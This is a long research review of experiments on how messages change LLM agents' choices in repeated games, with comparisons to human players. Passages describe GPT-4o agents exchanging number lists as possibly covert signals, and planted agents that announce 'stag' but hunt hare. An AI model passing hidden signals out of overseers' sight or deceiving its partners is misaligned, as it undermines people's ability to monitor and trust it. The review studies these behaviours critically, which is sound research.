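Messages could make play steadier because of their content or because they add reading and writing. In February, Lorè and Heydari left the cause open and suggested looking for it inside the models. Lorè and colleagues then ran three experiments. They replaced the latest message while keeping the rest of the game fixed, varied the message together with the partner's last move, and altered the models' internal calculations during play.

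### Replaying a game with a different message

For the replays, Lorè and colleagues took 20 dyads with messages from each of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing. With two agents and ten rounds per dyad, this gave 38,400 decisions. For each decision, they rebuilt the prompt the agent had seen, changed only the text just before the request for an action, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A and B, rescaled to add up to 1. Each prompt kept the earlier rounds as originally played, so a replayed choice never affected later rounds.

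The text the agent read before choosing took seven forms. The first was its partner's real message. The second was the agent's own sentence presented as the partner's, and the third was the partner's sentence presented as one the agent had sent. The fourth was the agent's own sentence presented as its own. The fifth and sixth used a placebo text stating that the sky is blue, grass is green, seven is odd and squares have four sides. The prompt introduced the placebo as unrelated text in one form and as the partner's message in the other. The seventh form had no text.

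### Splitting the chance of a switch

A replay yields probabilities instead of actions, so the researchers needed a version of the switching rate that works with probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of A in one round and *q* the probability of A in the next. If the agent drew its two actions independently, the chance that they differ would be:

*E* = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

Lorè and colleagues call this expected switching and split it into two parts:

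1. Multiplying out gives *E* = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.
2. The squared change in probability is (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*.
3. Subtracting this from *E* leaves *p* − *p*² + *q* − *q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*).

Expected switching is therefore the sum of drift, (*q* − *p*)², and uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Drift measures how far the agent's leaning moves between rounds, and uncertainty measures how undecided it is within each round.

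If the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.6, expected switching is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Drift contributes 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty contributes 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If the probability stays at 0.5, expected switching is 0.5, all from uncertainty. If an agent goes from always choosing A to always choosing B, expected switching is 1, all from drift.

### Real messages and placebo text

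The table shows by how many percentage points each text reduced expected switching, compared with no text. A negative number means that the text increased switching.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own sentence, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's sentence, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
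| Agent's own sentence | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Placebo, shown as unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Placebo, shown as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The plain placebo had more than half the effect of the partner's message in Qwen and about the same effect as that message in Falcon. Some of the stabilisation in these two models therefore does not depend on strategic content. Irrelevant text can matter in other tasks too. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) found that a message belonging to a different question changed between 4% and 30% of a receiving model's answers.

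The same placebo made all four models less stable when it appeared to come from the partner. In Qwen it raised expected switching by 8.2 points, a difference of 15.6 points from the plain version. But the models may have reacted to the oddness of a partner talking about grass in the middle of a negotiation.

This affects how large an effect we can attribute to the content of real messages. Lorè and colleagues estimate that effect at 21.1 points for Qwen by comparing the partner's message with the placebo attributed to the partner, but about 8 of those points are harm from the odd placebo. The real message was only about 5.5 points better than the plain placebo. A more natural control would be a message that a partner might send but that is not useful in the current round, such as one from another game.

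Qwen's behaviour depended heavily on who appeared to have written the message and hardly at all on who actually wrote it. A sentence Qwen had written worked as well as the partner's real message when it was presented as the partner's. The partner's sentence lost about two-thirds of its effect when it was presented as Qwen's own. So Qwen does not seem to have learned anything from the message about what this particular partner would do. That is unsurprising, since both agents ran the same model and were instructed not to reveal their actions.

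When Qwen's results are split into drift and uncertainty, the partner's message reduced uncertainty by 8.7 points and drift by 4.2, while the plain placebo reduced them by 6.4 and about 1. Any extra text made Qwen's choices less uncertain within each round, but the partner's message also kept its overall tendency steadier from one round to the next. In Gemma and Granite, the partner's message reduced uncertainty but increased drift enough to cancel the benefit.

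### Content and sender in other tasks

Larger models gave different results in a similar experiment outside game theory. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, on simulated office tasks such as payments that need approval. An agent received a recommendation from another agent and could check the requirements before acting, act at once or do nothing. When a requirement was unmet, teams of four broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real recommendation, 5.0% with a placebo in the same format and 1.0% with no message. The placebo therefore reproduced only a small part of the recommendation's effect.

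Most of a message's effect came from its recommendation. In a follow-up, agents who read advice to act at once broke the rules in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when a placebo replaced the same messages. For the 713 messages that recommended checking first, agents never broke the rules after reading the real text, but did so in 39 cases after reading the placebo. Changing only the sender's label lowered the violation rate by 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

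The contrast with Qwen may depend more on whether messages could name an action than on model size. An office agent that reads a recommendation knows what the sender wants it to do, whoever the sender is. The agents in the games could not name an action, so the apparent author of a message may have mattered more. Zhu designed the follow-up after seeing the earlier results, so its result needs a fresh test.

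Messages can also supply facts, which the game messages did not. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 4B different parts of another agent's message before it answered a question. The model was right 90% of the time when it saw only the facts and reasoning, about the same as with the full message, and 52% of the time when it saw only the suggested answer.

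### Why the latest message does not explain Granite

In full games, messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 percentage points, but in the replays its partner's latest message had almost no effect. Lorè and colleagues conclude that the large effect probably builds up over the game, through earlier messages, the agent's own sentences or the steadier play that follows. All of these were still in the prompt when they deleted the latest message. The latest message had a larger effect on Qwen, at 12.9 points, but this is still small compared with the 83.2-point fall in Qwen's switching in full games.

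Another possible reason is that expected switching cannot detect an agent that tends to alternate. Suppose a recorded agent played A in every round, and that deleting the latest message would make it 95% likely to change from its last action. In live play, it would switch in 95% of transitions. In the replay, its last recorded action is always A, so its probability of playing A is 5% in every round. Expected switching is then only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so the agent appears to switch rarely.

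Deleting one message might therefore have revived Granite's alternation without the measure showing it. The researchers could settle this with the existing data by calculating how likely each replayed choice was to differ from the action recorded in the previous round. They could also add messages to recorded games in which the agents were silent, to see whether one sentence can interrupt the alternation.

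### When words and actions point different ways

In the next experiment, Lorè and colleagues used the same decisions but rewrote the summary of the previous round. In every version, the agent had played A and its partner had played either A or B. In its new message, the partner said it would pursue either the mutually beneficial outcome or its own highest score.

The table shows how many percentage points the self-prioritising message added to expected switching, compared with the mutual-benefit message. The interaction is half the difference between the two columns before it. For Gemma, it is (11.9 + 24.3)/2 = 18.1.

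| Model | After the partner played A | After the partner played B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.2 | −3.6 | 3.4 |
| Falcon | +39.8 | −0.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma | +11.9 | −24.3 | 18.1 |
| Granite | +19.9 | −12.7 | 16.3 |

The selfish announcement made Gemma and Granite less stable after the partner cooperated and more stable after it defected. Averaging over the partner's moves would hide much of this. Qwen's average difference, for example, is only −0.2 points, which could wrongly suggest that the wording made no difference.

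For Falcon, Gemma and Granite, the interaction was 14 to 22 points in all four games. For Qwen, it was 6 to 7 points in the Stag Hunt and Harmony, about 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and undetectable in Snowdrift. The interaction appeared early in the game and did not grow steadily from round to round.

Lorè and colleagues conclude that the models interpret messages in light of the partner's recent behaviour. That is plausible, but a simpler process could produce the same reversal. In this invented example, the selfish message always lowers an agent's probability of A by 30 points, whatever the partner did before. For simplicity, the probability stays the same from round to round.

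| Partner's last action | Probability of A, mutual-benefit → selfish | Expected switching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% → 65% | 9.5% → 45.5% |
| B | 45% → 15% | 49.5% → 25.5% |

The selfish message raises expected switching by 36 points after the partner plays A and lowers it by 24 after the partner plays B, even though it shifts the agent's leaning by the same amount in both cases. The sign changes because an agent is least predictable when its probability of choosing A is near 50%. In every model, most of the measured interaction came from uncertainty (19.8 of 20.3 points for Falcon), which fits this explanation. Comparing the probability of A across the four combinations of message and last move would show whether the partner's last move really changed the message's effect.

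### Removing one direction from the late layers

The third experiment altered the models' activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every token. These numbers work like map coordinates, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a pattern across them can be described as a direction in that space.

Projecting out a direction removes the part of the activations that lies along it and leaves the rest alone. On a map, a point 3 km east and 4 km north of the origin would move to 3 km east and 0 km north if someone projected out the northward direction. The general formula is:

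*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *h* · *d* is how far *h* extends along *d*.

Lorè and colleagues used only the Prisoner's Dilemma and only Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers. At every second layer, they averaged the activations just before the choice, separately for the message about mutual benefit and the selfish message, and took the difference between the two averages as their direction. Each average included equal numbers of cases where the partner had just played A and where it had just played B.

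The models then played new ten-round games with messages. The researchers removed the direction at one layer whenever an agent chose an action, but not when it wrote a message. Each altered action became part of the history for later rounds. For each layer, they compared 60 altered games with 60 unaltered ones that had the same framings and random seeds.

Removal caused no significant increase in switching at any layer up to 18. The table shows the change in the switching rate at the later layers, in percentage points. An asterisk marks increases that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

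| Layer | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | +2 | −5 |
| 20 | +10* | +58* |
| 22 | +64* | +52* |
| 24 | +37* | +13* |
| 26 | −3 | +31* |
| 28 | +8 | +2 |

At layer 22, Qwen's switching rate rose from 6% to 70%, but its choices did not become random. Entropy, a measure of how undecided a choice is, averaged 0.125, where an even choice between two actions scores 0.693 and a 97% preference for one action scores about 0.13. Qwen therefore strongly favoured one action in most rounds, but the action it favoured kept changing.

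This resembles Qwen's play without messages in the same game, where its agents switched in 85% of transitions. Perhaps the removed component normally suppresses the agents' tendency to avoid their last answer. That explanation fits Falcon less well. Its switching rate rose by 58 points, so its altered agents switched at least 58% of the time, compared with 52% for Falcon agents playing without messages. Removing the direction may have done more than cancel the effect of messages, but the gap is small and the two figures come from different software.

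The experiment shows that play in these games depends on something in the late layers that the removal disrupts. Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions for comparison, so it does not show that this particular direction matters more than others. They used random directions only in a separate test, in which they added either the chosen direction or a random one to the activations in prompts without messages. From about layer 18, the chosen direction pushed both models towards A more than a random one did. At layer 22, the extra effect of adding one unit to Qwen's activations was enough to turn an even choice into a 55% preference for A.

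A fair control would have to remove a component of the same size, because a random direction usually captures very little of the activations. An experiment by Meng and colleagues illustrates why size matters. They recorded how a message changed a model's activations, then made the same change in a run without the message. This reproduced over 96% of the changes in the model's answers. Changes of the same size taken from a different message still reproduced 41% of them in one model and 55% in another.

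It is also unclear what the direction represents. The two messages differ in tone and in the action they favour, so the direction may partly represent a preference for the letter A. Swapping the letters would test this. Removing the direction in games without messages would show whether it is specific to messages.

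## Messages with larger models, several languages and human partners

In experiments by Lorè and colleagues, messages mostly made small models change their actions less often. Researchers who study larger models or human players rarely count these changes. They report cooperation rates, payoffs or inferred strategies, which give less information about how stable each player's choices are.

### Two large models in three languages

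*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma or Battle of the Sexes, either once or for ten rounds. Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish but did not reveal its partner's personality. In half the games, each agent wrote a message before every choice. With ten runs per combination, the experiment covered 4,320 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and about a third as many of Battle of the Sexes.

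These messages were much freer than those in the study by Lorè and colleagues, who allowed eight or nine words. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in English, Llama's messages averaged about 650 to 680 characters and GPT-4o's about 500 to 520. Agents could also announce their choices, and "I will choose" was one of the five most common terms in the Arabic messages.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used penalties, so lower numbers are better. The table shows how results changed when agents could send messages.

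| Model and game | English | Arabic | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, Prisoner's Dilemma | Lower penalties | Slightly lower in most cases | Higher penalties |
| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
| Llama 4, Battle of the Sexes | Often slightly lower rewards | Often slightly lower rewards | Equal or higher rewards |

Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their results support this only for Llama in English and, less consistently, in Arabic. Penalties rose in the other four combinations of model and language. The results appear only in bar charts, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

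The study's main question was whether messages widen the differences between languages that also appear in silent games. In Llama's Prisoner's Dilemmas, messages appear to have narrowed them. Penalties rose in Vietnamese, which still had the lowest average, and fell in English and Arabic. GPT-4o's penalties moved the same way in all three languages. The most likely case of a widening gap is Llama in Battle of the Sexes, where messages helped in Vietnamese and often hurt in English and Arabic. But this would widen the gap only if Vietnamese was already ahead, and the confidence intervals for this game were wide.

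The measure of cooperation has a flaw too. Buscemi and colleagues add up the two agents' penalties and treat a lower total as more cooperation. They used three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with these totals per round:

| Version | Both defect | One defects | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Mild | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Harsh | 16 | 10 | 10 |

In the harsh version, the total penalty is the same whether both agents cooperate or one exploits the other, so a fall in penalties could mean that messages made one agent easier to exploit.

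Without messages, Llama agents defected more after the first round, while with messages they cooperated at a steadier rate. GPT-4o agents defected more and more as the game went on, and messages made little difference. These round-by-round averages give some evidence about stability but, like trajectory RMSE, can hide switching by individual agents.

In repeated games of Battle of the Sexes, messages made coordination worse. Without messages, GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching fairly often. With messages, they improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama's coordination improved a little without messages and declined slightly with them. Perhaps both agents offered to give way and then failed to match again, but Buscemi and colleagues did not compare the agents' messages with their choices.

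### Can ten numbers carry a signal?

Agents might still coordinate when restricted to messages that people cannot easily read. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, January 2026), GPT-4o agents sent each other lists of ten numbers in messages that the prompt told them to write. The paper's definition of covert communication also includes signals hidden in an agent's choice of actions or its timing, but the experiment did not test these.

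Agents with cooperative or selfish personalities played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, the Stag Hunt and Harmony. In different conditions, they exchanged English messages, exchanged numbers with instructions to communicate, produced numbers for no stated purpose, received random numbers from a computer program, or played without messages. The numbers were decimal in some games and hexadecimal (base 16) in others. The agents played 50 one-shot games and 20 ten-round games for each combination.

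Buscemi and colleagues looked for signals by measuring the entropy of the numbers, or how evenly the agents used the available symbols. They divided it by its maximum, so a score of 1 means that agents used every symbol equally often and 0 means that they always sent the same one. An agent that used one of four symbols 70% of the time and the others 10% each would score 0.68. The table gives the range across the four games.

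| Source of the numbers | One-shot games | Repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to communicate, decimal | 0.39–0.54 | 0.21–0.62 |
| GPT-4o, told to communicate, hexadecimal | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.89 |
| GPT-4o, no stated purpose, decimal | about 0.96 | about 0.95 |
| Random-number program, decimal | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The low scores show that GPT-4o repeated certain numbers, mostly ones from the payoff table. In one-shot Harmony, where mutual cooperation earned 5 points, 65% of the decimal numbers it sent were 5s. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 82% were 0 or 1.

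However, low entropy is not evidence of communication. If an agent always sends 5, its messages have zero entropy and its partner learns nothing from them. The January study did not test whether the numbers varied with the sender's plans or changed what the receiver did.

Its comparison of how cooperation developed over ten rounds is no more convincing. Cooperation with decimal signals correlated at 0.49 with cooperation under English messages, but cooperation without messages correlated almost as strongly, at 0.44. Cooperation with hexadecimal signals correlated at only 0.38.

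The January paper also gives the wrong payoffs for Snowdrift. Read as rewards, its values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Buscemi and colleagues use correct payoffs in an expanded version from October. The message counts for Snowdrift also changed, while the one-shot counts for the other games did not, which suggests that they ran Snowdrift again. They had reported clear differences between types of message in repeated Snowdrift in January, but in the October version GPT-4o's cooperation in that game was nearly the same with every type.

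### Did the receivers respond?

In the October version, Buscemi and colleagues added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and tested whether the receiver's action depends on the message. For each combination of model, game and personalities, they took the most frequent number in the message and measured how much knowing it reduced uncertainty about the receiver's action. They then shuffled messages between games to see how strong a link would appear by chance.

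In one-shot games, the link between numbers and choices was significant in 21 of 60 combinations when agents used the numbers to communicate, and in 23 of 57 when the numbers had no stated purpose. Chance would produce about three in each group. None of 53 combinations showed a link when the random program supplied the numbers. Agents' choices seem to depend on numbers that another agent wrote, but the instruction to communicate made no difference. This contradicts the January conclusion that numbers matter strategically only when agents intend them as signals.

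The zero for random numbers is weak evidence, because the test could hardly have found a link even if the numbers did affect play. Their entropy is consistent with the program drawing evenly from the thousand numbers between 0 and 999. The test uses the most frequent number, but about 96% of lists of ten such numbers contain no repeats, so that number is usually arbitrary and almost never the same in two games. A fairer control would give each agent a list that another agent had written in a different game, which would keep the usual symbols but remove any connection to the current partner.

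Another problem is that one agent always wrote first, and the second read that message before writing its own. The first agent's list could therefore influence both its own later choice and its partner's reply, which would make the two correlated even if the first agent ignored the reply. The second agent's results do not have this problem, so reporting the two agents separately would be more informative.

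### English messages with four larger models

In the October experiment, the effect of English messages also varied among larger models. In the last round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated at least 88% of the time with every kind of numerical message but only 18% with English ones. In the one-shot version, selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 2% of the time with English messages and 53% with decimal signals. By contrast, GPT-4o's selfish and mixed pairs cooperated more with English messages than with numbers in the repeated game.

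The DeepSeek and Claude results may arise because an agent told to be selfish can express that in words, but not in numbers, and then acts in line with what it has written. Researchers could test this by letting agents read English messages without writing any.

Messages of random numbers changed how some models behaved. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated at least 85% of the time in most conditions, but only about 60% when they received random numbers. In repeated games, Claude Haiku cooperated more in the last round with any kind of message than with none, and random numbers tended to raise its cooperation more than English did.

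None of these results measures persistence. The prompts said that the game would last ten rounds, and the main results for repeated games come from the tenth round, where cooperation also depends on how a model responds to knowing that the round is the last.

### Peace settled before any message was read

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a repeated game in which persistence is easier to see. Two copies of the same model (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini) each chose whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but any attack ended the game. The agents did not know that the game would last at most ten periods. Each model played 20 games without messages and 20 with a public log that both agents could read and add to.

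War broke out in 52 of 80 games without the log (65%) and in 34 of 80 with it (42.5%). The effect varied between models. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell by 45 percentage points, while Sonnet never attacked in either condition.

Almost all the wars began in the first period.

| | Games | War in period 1 | Games still at peace | Later wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 80 | 51 | 29 | 1 |
| Public log | 80 | 33 | 47 | 1 |

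Games that stayed peaceful through the first period remained peaceful in 28 of 29 cases without messages and 46 of 47 with them, so peace was about equally stable in both conditions. The log increased the number of games that started peacefully, but it could hardly improve persistence because peace already lasted in almost all such games without messages.

Agents using the log could read a partner's message only in the next period, so none had read anything when they made their first choices. Chupilkin attributes the reduction in war partly to signalling and reciprocity, but the messages themselves cannot explain a difference that appeared before they arrived. Agents may have cooperated because they expected to be able to talk later, or because the longer prompt suggested cooperation. An experiment that announced a log but delivered no messages would show whether the first-period effect needs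 communication.

### What talking does between people

The evidence that communication raises cooperation is much stronger among people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews this research and names a 2010 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet as a main source. The meta-analysis found no statistically significant difference between the effects of talking once before play and talking throughout. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) suggest that discussion helps because people make commitments and then keep them. Lorè and colleagues cite Arechar and others (2017) among studies of how messages become credible through repeated interaction.

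The closest human comparison for the new experiment is a 2024 study by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round. Anwar and Georgalos calculated cooperation rates from its data, using the treatments in which both players saw the same information. People cooperated 26% of the time without communication, 79% when they could talk before each game and 90% when they could talk before each round.

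Talking repeatedly therefore helped more than talking once, but in that game each action had a 10% chance of being registered as its opposite. Even if both players always cooperated, at least one would appear to defect in 19% of rounds (1 − 0.9²). Repeated conversation may have helped because it let players explain these accidents and return to cooperation.

The effect of communication depends on its form. Anwar and Georgalos report that free conversation before play raised cooperation by 48 to 57 percentage points in Andres (2023), whereas Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) found no increase when strangers could make structured, binding promises.

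### People playing with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos used the same payoffs and chance of continuing as Dvorak and Fehrler, but without the errors. A player earned 30 points for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection, 37 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The 80% chance of another round was well above the 35% needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation.

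The 234 participants each played seven games. Most had GPT-5.2 as a partner and knew that it was an AI. Depending on their group, they could chat with it before every round, only before the first round of each game, or never. The AI kept no memory from one game to the next. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round.

| Partner and communication | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
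|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before each round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before each round | 76% | 69% |

One conversation raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. GPT-5.2's behavior hardly changed, as it opened with cooperation in about nine out of ten games or more in every treatment. Without chat, many people missed the gains from cooperating with it. With a tit-for-tat partner, always cooperating would earn an expected 150 points per game, while always defecting would earn 105.

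Anwar and Georgalos suggest that repeated chat added so little because the AI was predictable and left nothing to repair. That is plausible, but the game was also error-free, which may be just as important. They did not run a treatment in which two people chatted only once, so they cannot show that people would have gained more from repeated chat in the same game.

The difference between human and AI partners is uncertain. Participants cooperated 8 points more with the AI, which is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games. They also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with each other.

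The two treatments in which people chatted with the AI took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so any comparison between those pairs, including the one that gives the 35-point effect, also compares two groups of students. Location alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but it could explain the 8-point gap between partners.

### Strategies inferred from short games

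To infer strategies, Anwar and Georgalos assumed that each participant followed one of six rules and sometimes made mistakes. If the chance of a mistake is 10% per choice, five choices that all fit tit-for-tat have a likelihood of 0.9⁵ = 0.59 under that rule. If only four of the same choices fit constant cooperation, their likelihood under constant cooperation is 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.066, one-ninth as large. The method finds the mix of rules and the error rate that best fit all participants' choices.

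| Participants' estimated strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat each round | Human, chat each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

Constant defection almost disappeared once people could talk, and this is the most reliable result in the table. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for unconditional cooperation with the AI is weaker, because the difference in constant cooperation between human and AI partners is not quite significant (*p* = 0.062).

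Constant cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are hard to tell apart when nobody defects, because they all produce the same moves. Only 16% of rounds in the two AI chat treatments came after a defection, compared with 47% without chat. The apparent change from grim trigger to constant cooperation when chat became more frequent is based on those few rounds. Tit-for-tat was the best-fitting rule for the AI in all three treatments, with estimated shares of 90%, 47% and 64%.

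Counting defections gives better evidence about stability. At least one player defected in 64% of games without chat, 27% with one chat and 32% with chat before every round. Some of those games began with a defection, so they don't show cooperation breaking down. Participants opened with cooperation in 58%, 92% and 89% of games. When they did, cooperation lasted to the end in roughly 62% of games without chat, 80% with one chat and 77% with repeated chat, estimated by dividing the share of games without any defection by the share with cooperative openings. All sessions used the same game lengths, so length doesn't bias the comparison. Talking therefore seems to have made cooperation more persistent as well as more common, though these figures describe a person and an AI together, and the person was nearly always the first to defect.

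### Promises and threats from the AI

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did next. When the stated condition applied, players who had promised conditional cooperation cooperated 94% to 98% of the time, but those who had threatened to punish did so in only 54 of 108 cases. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants keep their promises but that their threats are largely bluff.

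Most of those statements came from GPT-5.2, however. With chat before every round, the AI threatened punishment in 64% of its chat turns and people did so in 1.6% of theirs. People therefore made only about 14 threats, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must have come from the AI. Nearly all the promises were the AI's too. These results are therefore very limited evidence of whether people, rather than a chatbot, keep their word.

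The 50% rate also does not prove that the AI was bluffing. The comparison covers threats made after the partner had defected in the previous round. An AI that wrote "I will cooperate now, but if you defect again I will too" and then cooperated would have done what it said, yet it could count as failing to punish. Checking whether the AI punished the partner's next defection would distinguish empty threats from offers of a second chance.

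## Messages and promises in groups

An agreement is more likely to fail when more agents have to keep it. If each agent independently keeps its word 95% of the time, all of them do so in about 90% of rounds with two agents, 81% with four and 60% with ten. Agents in a group can use messages to settle on one of several equilibria, promise to act against their own interest, or negotiate a rule for sharing something.

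### One word before a four-player hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou had Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a three-round Stag Hunt together. An agent that hunts stag earns 10 points if the other three also hunt stag and nothing otherwise. An agent that hunts hare earns 3 points whatever the others do. In some games, each agent broadcast one word to the group before choosing.

According to the published abstract, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 48.3% with them.

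The payoffs help explain why groups failed to cooperate in silence. If each of the other three agents independently hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag earns 10*q*³ on average. This exceeds the 3 earned by hunting hare only if *q* is above 0.67. With one partner and the same payoffs, *q* would only need to exceed 0.3. An agent that puts *q* at 0.5 should therefore hunt stag with one partner, where it earns 5 on average, and hare with three, where stag earns only 1.25. Silence was less damaging in groups made up of two pairs of models from the same family, which cooperated 52% of the time.

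Here a message can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If all four expect the others to hunt stag, none gains by switching. Saying "stag" is also more credible here than a promise to cooperate is in Lorè and Heydari's two-player version, where a player who means to defect still earns more if the partner cooperates. In the four-player game, a hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do, and so has nothing to gain by misleading them.

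"Stag" made up 73% of the words that agents sent in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action. This difference may partly explain why single words helped here but sometimes reduced stability in Lorè and Heydari's 50-agent networks.

The prompts with and without messages also gave the models different instructions. Models without messages had to analyse "the risk of coordination failure" before choosing, while those with messages had to consider whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test a random word in place of the message, so some of the improvement may come from these instructions.

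Another version of the paper gives the rate with messages as 96.7% (29/30), twice the published figure (29/60). Each round with messages has two stages, and counting both in the total would halve the rate, but neither version explains the change. Lahlou and two other colleagues cited the higher figure in June 2026, after the published version appeared, and their own results with the same game are closer to that figure.

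### When one agent says "stag" and hunts hare

The later study, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), ran the game for five rounds at temperature 0, with messages throughout. In some games, the researchers made one or two agents always announce "stag" but hunt hare. The table shows how often the other agents hunted stag, over 20 games per row.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
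|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One agent that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Cooperation declined slightly even without a liar. Messages made full cooperation common but did not guarantee it, with all four agents hunting stag in 77% of rounds.

When one agent always lied, the rules made it impossible for the group to succeed. The other agents went on hunting stag after they had seen the lie, even though hare was then the better choice. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good in every game in which they were not the liar, but Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for Qwen and Llama.

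El Mir and colleagues describe these two patterns as stable types of model, but GPT-4o fits neither. It switched permanently to hunting hare, or hunted hare from the start, in all 27 of its games in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six.

The liar gains nothing from the deception either, since it earns 3 points a round instead of the 10 it would earn by hunting stag with the others. The experiment therefore tests sabotage, such as by a faulty or hostile agent, rather than the temptation to break a promise.

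Agents also cooperated less when told that they were missing some messages. El Mir and colleagues arranged four agents in a ring, where each saw only its two neighbours' messages. The whole group hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction, and in 100% when it did not. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the explanation made agents more cautious about players they could not hear. However, the second prompt also left out the number of players, so agents may have responded as if they had heard from everyone. The same prompt change raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when every agent could see every message.

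### More cooperation, lower payoffs

More cooperation and higher payoffs go together in the Stag Hunt, but they did not when Madmoun and Lahlou added messages to a ten-round public goods game. Four agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Afterwards, an agent could spend a token to take three from another agent.

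With messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128. At those contribution rates, each agent should have earned about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them, before any punishment. The losses from punishment must therefore have roughly doubled, from about 73 tokens per agent to 158. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to agents exploiting and punishing those who announced cooperative intentions.

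With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480. A contributed token then comes straight back to its owner, so there is no longer any conflict for a message to resolve. (Full contribution over ten rounds should have earned 800 tokens, so either the agents kept punishing one another or these games were shorter.)

### One round of plans, announcements and actions

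Studying promises that agents choose to break requires knowing what the agents intended when they made them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded intentions, announcements and actions separately. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Each model played each game 20 times in groups of five copies of itself, with ten rounds per game, which gives 1,000 decisions per model and game.

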